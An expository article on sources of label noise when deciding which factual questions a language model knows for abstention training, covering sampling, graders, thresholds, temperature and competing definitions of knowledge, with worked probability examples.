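# Sources of label noise when classifying which questions a language model knows

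## How questions are labeled as known or unknown

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a short factual question, it will almost always produce an answer, even if it did not reliably learn the fact in training. The resulting fluent but false answers are called hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as the refusal to answer a query. The survey covers several reasons for refusing, including that nobody could answer the question or that answering it would be harmful. The relevant reason here is that the question has a settled answer that the model does not know.

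Chat models rarely abstain without training for it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, searched the responses of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure", and found very few. Abstention training tries to change this by showing the model thousands of questions, some paired with an answer and the others with a refusal. Whoever builds the training set must first label each question as known, if it should get an answer, or unknown, if it should get a refusal.

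Developers label questions by testing the model they plan to train, because different models have learned different facts and no general list of hard questions can supply the labels. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from its own answers, it correctly answered or rightly declined 74.75% of test questions, compared with 69.0% when they used labels made from another model, Mistral-7B. The test mislabels some questions, and these errors are called label noise.

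### From a question to a training target

Labeling starts with a set of questions that have reference answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) uses questions from EntityQuestions, which was built from the Wikidata database, and excludes the roughly 4% that had more than one correct answer. One of the remaining questions is "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is a district of Belize, and the reference answer is Punta Gorda.

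Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-M, a Google model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Such a model only continues text, so their prompt put four solved questions, called exemplars, before the one they wanted answered. Each exemplar had the same form as that question, asking for the capital of a place and giving the answer. Exemplars show the model what kind of answer should follow, but they also make particular answers more likely, so the researchers drew ten different sets of four at random.

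The model then generates answers, assigning a probability to each possible next token at every step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which can first be adjusted with a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so less likely tokens are drawn more often. Temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Some methods also restrict sampling to the *k* most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* (top-p).

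For the Toledo question, PaLM 2-M's greedy answer was Punta Gorda with some sets of exemplars and Belmopan with others. Belmopan is a near miss because it is the capital of Belize as a whole. This wrong answer was also the model's most probable continuation, chosen without random sampling.

A grader then marks each answer right or wrong. The grader may be a string-matching rule, a person, or a second language model, called an LLM judge. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer after normalization, which removes trivial differences such as capitalization. Lexical matching is looser and accepts any response that contains a reference answer. If the reference answer is "Punta Gorda", the response "The capital is Punta Gorda" fails exact match but passes lexical matching, while "Belmopan" fails both.

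The published example does not give the full tally, but if six of ten answers were Punta Gorda and four were Belmopan, the share correct would be 0.6. This share estimates the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the probability that it answers correctly under a stated prompt and decoding setting. Gekhman and colleagues call their version P<sub>Correct</sub> and define it over random exemplars as well as random draws, so it describes the model's behavior across many prompts of one kind.

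A question is labeled known if the share of correct answers is at least some threshold τ, meaning *k*/*n* ≥ τ for *k* correct answers out of *n*. The Toledo question is known at a threshold of 0.5 but unknown at 0.7. The method for turning graded answers into a label is called the labeling rule. Other labeling rules are possible, such as labeling a question known if at least one answer is correct. A borderline question is one whose expected accuracy is close to the threshold, so a second round of sampling could easily flip its label.

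The last step is to choose the training target, the text that the model should learn to produce. For known questions, the target is either the reference answer or, as in Cheng and colleagues' recipe, a correct response that the model gave during sampling. For unknown questions, it is usually a fixed refusal; theirs opens with "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable after the question.

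### How far the recipes differ

Researchers have implemented the outline above in different ways. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They put the question in the "certain" set if the two matched and in the "uncertain" set otherwise. In their main version, the training target keeps the reference answer and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model is not trained to withhold answers. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

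Later methods mostly sample ten answers per question. CRaFT, introduced by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, does this for open-ended questions, then narrows the selection by how consistent the answers are and how correctness shifts in a trial round of training. CASAL (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) changes one layer of the model, without writing any refusal text, so that the internal activations for unknown questions move further in the direction that already separates them from known ones.

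| Recipe | Answers per question | Grader | Known label if | Training target for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | One | Match with reference answer | The answer is correct | Reference answer plus "I am unsure" |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ten at temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | Lexical matching | All ten are correct | Fixed refusal sentence |
| CRaFT (Zhu and colleagues) | Ten at temperature 1.0 | Exact match | Share correct reaches a set threshold | "I don't know" |
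| CASAL (Yang and colleagues) | Ten at temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | Lexical matching (its accuracy metric) | Seven or more are correct; unknown if seven or more are wrong; others dropped | Shifted internal activations |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Ten prompts, each with one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 | Exact match | At least one of the 170 is correct | Reference answer; "I don't know" in a side experiment |

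If the invented tally of six correct answers out of ten held at every temperature, which it would not, R-Tuning's label would depend on a single answer with a 60% chance of being right. Cheng and colleagues' rule would mark the question unknown, CASAL would discard it, and CRaFT's label would depend on the threshold. Gekhman and colleagues' rule would mark it known. They did classify the Toledo question as known, in a middle category called MaybeKnown for questions that greedy decoding gets right under some prompts and wrong under others.

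In their counts, the model answered 19,528 of the 81,700 training questions (24%) correctly by greedy decoding under all ten prompts. For 54,027 questions (66%), at least one of its 170 answers was correct. So about 42% of the questions would be labeled known under a lenient reading of the same answers and unknown under a strict one. The method also requires more than 15 million runs of the model for the full dataset, which may be one reason ten samples have become the usual number.

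Published shares of "known" questions are therefore hard to compare. On questions from TriviaQA, a widely used trivia dataset, Cheng and colleagues counted 45% as known to Llama-2-7b-chat, while the counts from Yang and colleagues work out to 70% for Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model probably does know more, but Yang and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature and labeled a question as known even if three of ten answers were wrong. We can't tell from the two percentages how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the labeling method.

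Another R-Tuning variant uses no reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are: *u* = −Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> ln *p*<sub>j</sub>, where *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the ten taken by the *j*-th distinct answer. A six-to-four split gives 0.67. Ten identical answers give 0, so a model that answered Belmopan all ten times would appear completely certain. The half of the questions with the highest entropy go into the uncertain set, regardless of how many the model knows.

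### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label can be considered wrong if it differs from the one the rule would assign given the exact expected accuracy and a grader that never erred. Whether the rule captures what "known" ought to mean is a separate dispute. A wrong label can mark a known question as unknown or an unknown question as known, and the two errors have different harmful effects.

When a known question is labeled unknown, its training target is a refusal, so the model learns to decline a question it would have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal. The error may also affect other questions. Zhu and colleagues found many pairs of questions that are close together in the model's internal representation but have opposite labels. They argue that such pairs give the model contradictory training signals and push it toward refusing too much. Some of these pairs may be labeled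 correctly, since a model can know one district's capital but not another's, but mislabeled questions would create more of them.

When an unknown question is labeled as known, its training target is an answer, so the model learns to produce a specific fact it has no good grounds to produce. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately created this situation by training a model on reference answers to questions it never got right. The model learned those examples slowly, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. They interpret this as the model learning a general habit of answering without support.

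Using the model's own responses as targets reduces this problem, because the model generated the answer at least once. But if the grader accepted a wrong response by mistake, the training text contains a falsehood. This can happen when a rambling reply names Belmopan as the capital but also mentions the correct answer, Punta Gorda.

Both kinds of error can also affect the evaluation. Cheng and colleagues label their test questions by the same procedure and count a refusal as correct only if the question is labeled unknown. If a model declines to answer the Toledo question, its score depends on chance variation in the ten samples used to label that question.

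### Random error and systematic error

More sampling reduces some label errors but not others. It reduces random error because chance variation in the sampled answers averages out. If the expected accuracy on the Toledo question is 0.6, ten samples will contain between four and eight correct answers about nine times in ten. A threshold of 0.5 falls inside that range, so the question could be labeled either known or unknown. With a thousand samples, the share correct will be between 0.57 and 0.63 about nineteen times in twenty, so the label will almost always be correct.

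Systematic error pushes the same way every time. Graders are the obvious source. A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For expected accuracy *p*, the share of answers accepted in the long run is

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

A grader might never accept a wrong answer to the Toledo question but reject a quarter of the correct ones, perhaps because the model sometimes writes "Punta Gorda Town". Since 60% of the model's answers are correct, the accepted share would approach 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 as the number of samples grows. At a threshold of 0.5, the question would be wrongly labeled unknown, and taking more samples would make this error more likely.

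Exact match sometimes rejects correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that it had rejected and judged 90 of them to be wrong. Of the other ten, six were paraphrases of the reference answer and four were more or less specific than it. Because the sample included only rejected answers, these figures do not directly give the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts.

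Exemplars can cause systematic or random error, depending on how they are chosen. If every sample comes from one fixed prompt, that prompt influences all of them in the same way. If each sample uses fresh exemplars, their influence varies randomly and averages out. Gekhman and colleagues found that when they used fewer than ten prompts, the trained model scored higher on the questions labeled unknown, which suggests that it had known some of them all along. Greedy decoding from a single prompt is the extreme case, because every rerun produces the same label, even if that label is wrong because the prompt happens to favor Belmopan.

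Using different decoding settings for labeling and for use also causes systematic label errors. Cheng and colleagues label at temperature 1.0 but test nearly all their trained models with greedy decoding. They label a question unknown if the original model answers it correctly only eight times out of ten at temperature 1.0, even if it answers correctly with greedy decoding.

Systematic errors also tend to cluster. A grader that mishandles people with several names will mark many related questions unknown, and a model can learn that pattern but not random errors. Relabeling the data and counting how many labels change is a natural way to check quality, but it exposes only random errors. To find systematic errors, someone has to read the graded answers.

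## Four definitions of knowing an answer

Whether a label is wrong depends on what it means to know an answer, and researchers who label questions define this differently. Some require the model to answer reliably, while others accept a single correct answer. Others treat knowledge as a matter of degree, and still others look for signs of it inside the model.

### Reliable answering

Cheng and colleagues count a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are correct. They concede that it is hard to determine which questions a model knows, because its confidence varies across facts. They therefore treat the threshold as a strategic choice about how conservative or aggressive the model should be, with a higher threshold making it more conservative.

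The definition fits the ordinary use of "know". We would not say that someone knows the capital of Toledo District if they answered Punta Gorda on Monday and Belmopan on Tuesday. It also fits how people use chat models, since a user normally sees one answer and cannot tell whether it was correct by chance.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, extend the requirement from one question to several about the same fact. In one example, a model can name the club where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk) but cannot name the famous band that played its first gig there. They write two questions in each direction and sample eight responses to each at temperature 1. The grade for a question is *g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* and *i* are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. They count the model as knowing the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for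 all four questions.

They also define a weaker state. A model *encodes* a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the source text leading up to the fact and ask for the missing piece. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98%, but they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without generating reasoning first. The label for a large minority of facts therefore depends on which state counts as knowing.

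The main objection to the all-ten rule is that a single wrong answer makes a question count as unknown, even if the model usually gets it right. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the rule labels the question unknown about 40% of the time. Defenders of the rule can reply that having fewer false answers justifies the needless refusals, or they can switch to a majority rule like the one Calderon and colleagues use. But even a majority rule labels facts unknown when the model has stored them but usually fails to recall them. When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know.

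### Any success

Those recovered facts are a good reason to use a more lenient definition. Gekhman and colleagues reason that if a model sometimes gives the correct answer, it "must have some association with the relevant fact". Their scheme, SliCK, labels a question unknown only if every answer is wrong, then divides the known questions by how easily the model produces the correct answer. In the table, *P*(*T* = 0) is the share of correct greedy answers across ten prompts, and *P*(*T* > 0) is the share of correct answers among answers sampled at temperature 0.5.

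| SliCK category | Condition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | *P*(*T* = 0) = 1 | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < *P*(*T* = 0) < 1 | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | *P*(*T* = 0) = 0 and *P*(*T* > 0) > 0 | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | *P*(*T* = 0) = 0 and *P*(*T* > 0) = 0 | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

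The known categories add up to 64%, slightly below the 66% of training questions counted earlier. The lenient rule suits a study of how training on new facts affects a model, because the mistake to avoid is calling a fact new when the model has already learned it.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding or penalizing its outputs. The model being trained generates 16 responses to each question. If at least one final answer is correct, the question is labeled "within" the boundary of what the model can do, and otherwise it is labeled "beyond". For a question within the boundary, the abstention part of the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a refusal. For a question beyond it, this part is +1 for a refusal. It is 0 for a wrong answer in either case.

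Huang and colleagues argue that a model can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. It may lack the knowledge, in which case it should decline, or it may have the knowledge but make a mistake while working out the answer. If one attempt out of 16 succeeded, the mistake is recoverable, and rewarding refusal would teach the model to give up on something it can do. They tested this on mathematics and commonsense reasoning, where a single bad step can ruin a long solution. A one-word factual answer leaves less room for such mistakes, so the argument is weaker for the questions considered here.

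They describe the boundary as "policy-relative", meaning that it depends on the point in training, the number of samples and the decoding settings. The label does not establish that the fact is missing from the model's weights. If *p* is the expected accuracy, the chance of no success in *K* independent samples is (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. After 16 failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/16</sup>, or about 17%. The model may therefore correctly answer a question marked "beyond" once in every seven or eight attempts.

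Counting any success as knowledge can include lucky guesses. Journalism is a common enough occupation that a model could name it without having learned anything about Scott McGrew. If it guessed evenly among twenty occupations, it would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 160 samples. SliCK partly addresses this by putting such cases in a separate category, WeaklyKnown, which helps predict performance after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a natural mix of questions, the model correctly answered about 14% of WeaklyKnown test questions and 2% of Unknown ones. That is some evidence of partial knowledge, but not proof, because a question that was easy to guess before training would still be easy to guess afterward.

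### Knowledge as a degree

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use no threshold in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They call the share of correct answers among those sampled at temperature 1 the ground truth, so their target is an estimate of expected accuracy.

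The training data came from 30 sampled answers per question. If 20 were correct and 10 were wrong, the data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 copies marked "I don't know". These conflicting labels train a predictor to output the fraction of correct answers. If it outputs probability *c* for this question, its loss is −20 ln *c* − 10 ln(1 − *c*), which is lowest at *c* = 2/3.

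Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, write out the same quantity as a sum over every response *r* that the model could give:

Accuracy(*q*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *p*(*r* | *q*) × 1[*r* is correct].

The last factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Ni and colleagues estimate the sum from 20 samples at temperature 1, and aim for a model whose stated confidence equals that sum.

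The argument for treating knowledge as a matter of degree is that nothing special happens inside a model when its expected accuracy on a question crosses 0.5 or reaches 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives different labels to questions with expected accuracies of 0.49 and 0.51, but the same label to questions with 0.51 and 0.99.

An abstention dataset needs a threshold on *p*, the probability that the model's answer is correct, because the model must either answer or decline. That threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. Answering is worthwhile on average if *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.5, and if it does nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9. The same question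 could therefore be labelled known for a trivia game and unknown for a medical chatbot, even if both labels use the same accurate estimate of *p*.

A harder objection is that expected accuracy does not distinguish remembering from guessing. A model that picks blindly among three plausible cities will be right a third of the time, and a model with a faint memory of the right city can have the same accuracy. The risk of a wrong answer is the same for the reader, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether training could elicit the fact.

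Kadavath and colleagues point out that the trained predictor might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing about the particular model, a problem that direct sampling avoids. They checked for this with two models of roughly equal ability but different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, and swapping the training labels had a small effect. So the predictions do reflect the individual model, but apparently only a little. The predictions were also poorly calibrated on kinds of task missing from the training data, so P(IK) is a risky substitute for sampling on a new set of questions.

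### Internal belief

Expected accuracy depends on the world as well as the model. If a country moved its capital, a model that kept naming the old one would lose accuracy without any change to its weights. Some researchers therefore measure how consistent the model's answers are, which requires no reference answers.

In *KA2L*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use agreement to find facts worth teaching to a model. They sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning, using a separate language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy, with the formula that R-Tuning's variant applies to distinct answers. Questions with low entropy are labeled known, and those with high entropy are labeled unknown. Finally, they train a small neural network to predict the label from the model's hidden states,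 the internal activations it computes while reading the question, so that later questions need no sampling.

Yin and colleagues choose the cutoff that minimizes the average squared difference between each question's entropy and its label, with 0 for known and 1 for unknown. Although they call this threshold dynamic, it is about 0.5 for any dataset, because a label of 1 fits a question with entropy *s* better than a label of 0 whenever (*s* − 1)² < *s*², or *s* > 0.5. With ten samples, a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33 and an eight-to-two split has an entropy of 0.50, so a question is labeled known only if nearly all the samples agree. The rule is almost as strict about agreement as that of Cheng and colleagues, but it doesn't require the shared answer to be correct.

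The grouping can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues list ten answers to a question about which team has won the most Super Bowls: seven variants of "Pittsburgh Steelers", two of "Tom Brady" and one of "Green Bay Packers". If all seven variants were in one group, the entropy would be 0.80. The question appears among those with entropies of roughly 1.3 to 1.7, so the grouping step probably counted some of the variants as different answers. Even without reference answers, this method still requires judging whether two answers match.

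The main objection to agreement is that models can be consistently wrong, as with ten answers of Belmopan. Ni and colleagues found that agreement correlated highly with correctness for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that the model was generally overconfident. They therefore train on agreement first, which requires no correctness labels, and then correct for its errors with a few graded questions. Training on agreement and then on 1,000 questions with correctness labels gave about 98% of the performance they got from labeling all 560,000.

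Hidden states offer another route, for a different reason: a model may store a fact that its answers fail to show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this by asking how well a model ranks answers. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect candidates, score every candidate, and form all the pairs that contain one of each. The model's knowledge of the answer is

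*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A perfect ranking gives *K* = 1. External scores use the probability that the model generates the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a linear classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

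One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The two correct candidates (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the model's responses when asked about each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. But the probe gave its top candidate, Volvo Buses, only a 0.465 probability of being correct. *K* measures whether correct answers rank above wrong ones, which can happen even when the probe gives all of them low probabilities.

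The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1 from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used an LLM judge to grade them. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it to the candidates by hand. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

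For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. A rule that labels questions by the model's sampled answers would mark these questions unknown, even with as many samples as a developer could practically draw.

A probe may not detect knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If so, a false answer with strong associations, such as BMW for the B58, could look much like a true one to the probe. *Inside-Out* partly addresses this concern by requiring its probe to rank the right answer above tempting wrong answers to the same question, many of which the model generated. But *Inside-Out* trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered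 correctly by greedy decoding, on the assumption that the model knew those answers. The internal measure therefore still relies on the model's outward behavior for its training examples of knowledge.

A second objection is that a fact the model never states is of no use to the person asking. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein argue that attributing a belief to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A good ranking is evidence of accuracy, but it is less clear that the model uses a fact that has no visible effect on 1,000 answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may simply be stored facts that the right prompt or context could bring out. If so, there would be reason to improve the prompt before training the model to refuse, but it would also mean that the facts were never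 accessible only through the model's internals.

### Three correct answers out of ten

Yin and colleagues asked the model which country the Häagen-Dazs ice cream brand originated in. In ten samples, the model gave the correct answer, the United States, twice. It answered Poland four times, Scandinavia twice, and Belgium and Jamaica once each. Suppose one of the Poland answers had been the United States instead, so that three of the ten were correct.

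| Definition | Label | What counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable answering | Unknown | The three correct answers, and any lucky run that reaches the threshold |
| Any success | Known | The seven wrong answers, and any run with no correct answer |
| Degree | 0.3, with no label until someone sets a cut | The gap between 0.3 and the true expected accuracy |
| Internal belief, by agreement | Unknown | A chance cluster of matching answers, or a mistake in grouping them |
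| Internal belief, by hidden states | Cannot be read from the tally | Errors by the probe; all ten answers may mislead |

If the expected accuracy really is 0.3, relabeling with another ten samples would rarely change either behavioral label, although the two rules give opposite labels. The new samples would contain a majority of correct answers about 5% of the time and no correct answers about 3% of the time. The degree to which the model knows the answer is much less certain, because three correct answers in ten samples are compatible with an expected accuracy anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.65, at 95% confidence.

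Agreement depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. With three answers each for the United States (the correct answer) and Poland, two for Scandinavia, and one each for Belgium and Jamaica, the entropy is 1.50, well above the cutoff. If all seven wrong answers had been Poland, the entropy would have been 0.61, and the model would have appeared more knowledgeable even though its accuracy was the same and it favored a single false answer.

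No further experiment could show which of the four definitions gives the true label, because there is no independent record of what a model knows. *Inside-Out* notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models, and Huang and colleagues warn against treating even 64 samples as an oracle. But each label can still be tested as a prediction. Reliable answering predicts whether the next answer will be right, and any success predicts whether more attempts would find the answer. Expected accuracy predicts how often a user will be misled. A probe's ranking predicts whether a better way of choosing among answers would help. In *Inside-Out*, letting the probe pick from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% with greedy decoding.

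### Where the definitions part

Taking more samples per question brings an estimate of expected accuracy closer to a fixed value, but it makes the any-success rule more lenient and the all-correct rule stricter. A question with an expected accuracy of 1% has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten independent samples and an 82% chance in 170. A question with an expected accuracy of 99% has a 90% chance of passing the all-correct rule with ten samples and only an 18% chance with 170.

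The four definitions also treat prompts differently. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a model does not know a fact if it fails on one phrasing, whereas SliCK counts success with one set of exemplars as enough to show that it does. Expected accuracy can be averaged over prompts or computed for a single prompt, so developers who choose differently estimate different quantities. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge over all paraphrases of a question but measures it with one wording to limit computation.

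A question fails the all-correct rule if the grader rejects even one correct answer, and it passes the any-success rule if the grader accepts even one wrong answer. Either mistake shifts an estimate of expected accuracy by only one sample's worth. Agreement needs no reference answers but depends on deciding which answers mean the same thing. *Inside-Out* relies mainly on the continuous score *K* because the result of its perfect-ranking test can flip if the judge misgrades a single candidate.

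The choice of definition affects training most directly for borderline questions. The training target for the Häagen-Dazs question is a refusal if knowing requires reliable answering, and an answer if any success counts. Kadavath and colleagues would keep the question in the data with both marks, in a ratio of three to seven. Yin and colleagues say questions like it lie on the model's "knowledge boundary", but they still classify it as unknown under their cutoff.

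## How temperature and the number of samples change the label

Expected accuracy depends on the decoding setting as well as the question. If a developer lowers the temperature, the model's chance of answering the Toledo question correctly changes, so the right label may change too. Taking more samples doesn't change that chance, but it gives a more precise estimate of it.

### What temperature does to one question

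Before it picks a token, a model computes a score *z*, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function divides the logits by the temperature *T* and turns them into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub>(*T*) = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*).

Sampling at temperature *T* is equivalent to raising each token's temperature-1 probability to the power 1/*T* and then dividing by the total. Suppose an answer is one token long and the three possible tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Greedy decoding always picks the first of the three.

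The table shows how often ten samples would get this question labeled "known" if the correct answer is the model's first choice, and how often if it is the second.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Seven of ten, correct answer first | Seven of ten, correct answer second | At least one of ten, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 17% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.15 | 31% | 0.6% | 96% |
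| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 54% | 0.3% | 93% |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely. It also makes labels more repeatable, because every probability in the table eventually reaches 0% or 100%. But repeatable labels can still mislead by exaggerating modest differences. At temperature 1, the model answers correctly 50% of the time in one case and 30% of the time in the other, while greedy decoding always labels the first "known" and the second "unknown".

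Lowering the temperature can raise the probability of the second most likely answer before reducing it to 0 at temperature 0. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44 at temperature 1 and eleven others have 0.01 each, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the second answer's probability to 0.49, because the eleven unlikely answers lose nearly all of theirs.

Most answers have several tokens, and the model applies the temperature at each one. This matters when a correct answer can begin in more than one way. Suppose two openings, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, lead to the correct answer, and a third, with a probability of 0.45, leads to a wrong one. The model is right 55% of the time at temperature 1, 43% of the time at 0.5, and never with greedy decoding.

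Top-p can remove answers altogether. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.8 at temperature 1 keeps the first two tokens and discards the third. If the third token is the correct answer, it will never be sampled, whereas without the cutoff it would appear at least once in ten samples 89% of the time.

Published methods combine a temperature, a top-p and a labeling rule, so the effects compound. Yang and colleagues use a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which would give a correct first answer in this example a probability of 0.67. Their rule requires at least seven of ten answers to be correct, so it would label the question known 58% of the time. Cheng and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, which would leave the probability at 0.5. Their rule requires all ten answers to be correct, so it would label the question known about once in a thousand runs.

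### The chance of a known label

These percentages come from the binomial distribution. Suppose each of *n* samples is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. Any particular sequence with *k* correct answers has probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, and there are C(*n*, *k*) such sequences, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the rule requires at least *m* correct answers, the chance of a known label is

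*r* = Σ<sub>*k*=*m*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

For the all-ten rule, the sum has a single term, *p*<sup>10</sup>, so a question with an expected accuracy of 0.95 passes only 60% of the time. The seven-of-ten rule has four terms, which for a question with an expected accuracy of 0.7 are 0.267, 0.233, 0.121 and 0.028, and add up to 0.65. That question's expected accuracy equals the threshold, but it passes more than half the time because a score of exactly seven counts as known.

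When a rule combines several questions, the chances of passing each one multiply. Under the four-question majority rule of Calderon and colleagues, a model with an accuracy of 0.7 on each question has an 81% chance of answering correctly in a majority of samples on any one question, but only a 42% chance of doing so on all four. At an accuracy of 0.9, the chance for all four is 98%. The rule therefore labels many facts unknown even though the model's accuracy on them is well above the nominal threshold of 0.5.

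### When two labeling runs disagree

If a developer labels the same question twice with fresh samples, the two runs disagree with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), because "known" then "unknown" has probability *r*(1 − *r*) and the reverse order is equally likely. The probability of disagreement peaks at 0.5, when a run is equally likely to give either label. The next table applies this formula to a threshold of 0.7.

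| Expected accuracy | Known, 10 samples | Runs disagree, 10 samples | Known, 40 samples | Runs disagree, 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 28% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 47% | 13% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 46% | 58% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 21% | 96% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 3% | over 99% | under 1% |

Extra samples make the label more reliable unless a question's expected accuracy is at the threshold, where the label stays close to a coin flip. If we call a question uncertain when its chance of being labeled known is between 10% and 90%, the range of expected accuracy for uncertain questions narrows from 0.45–0.81 with ten samples to 0.59–0.77 with 40 and 0.65–0.74 with 160. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

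The number of labels affected depends on how many questions fall inside the band. If expected accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs of ten samples each would give different labels to about 16% of questions, two runs of 40 to 8%, and two runs of 160 to 4%. The percentages are probably lower for real question sets, since the model nearly always or almost never gets many of the questions right.

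Yang and colleagues' version of the rule drops questions whose measured accuracy falls in a middle range, which changes how runs disagree. A question with an expected accuracy of 0.5 gets a known label 17% of the time, gets an unknown label 17% of the time, and is left out of the training set the rest of the time. Two runs would give it opposite labels only 6% of the time, but they would often disagree about whether to include it.

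### Rules whose threshold moves

Under the any-success rule, each additional sample gives a question another chance to pass, so more samples do not stabilize the label in the same way. A question with an expected accuracy of 0.01 is labeled known about 10% of the time with ten samples and 80% of the time with 160. Two runs also disagree more often with 160 samples (32% of the time) than with ten (17%). The label becomes stable only at several hundred samples, when the question is labeled known even though the model gets it wrong 99 times in 100.

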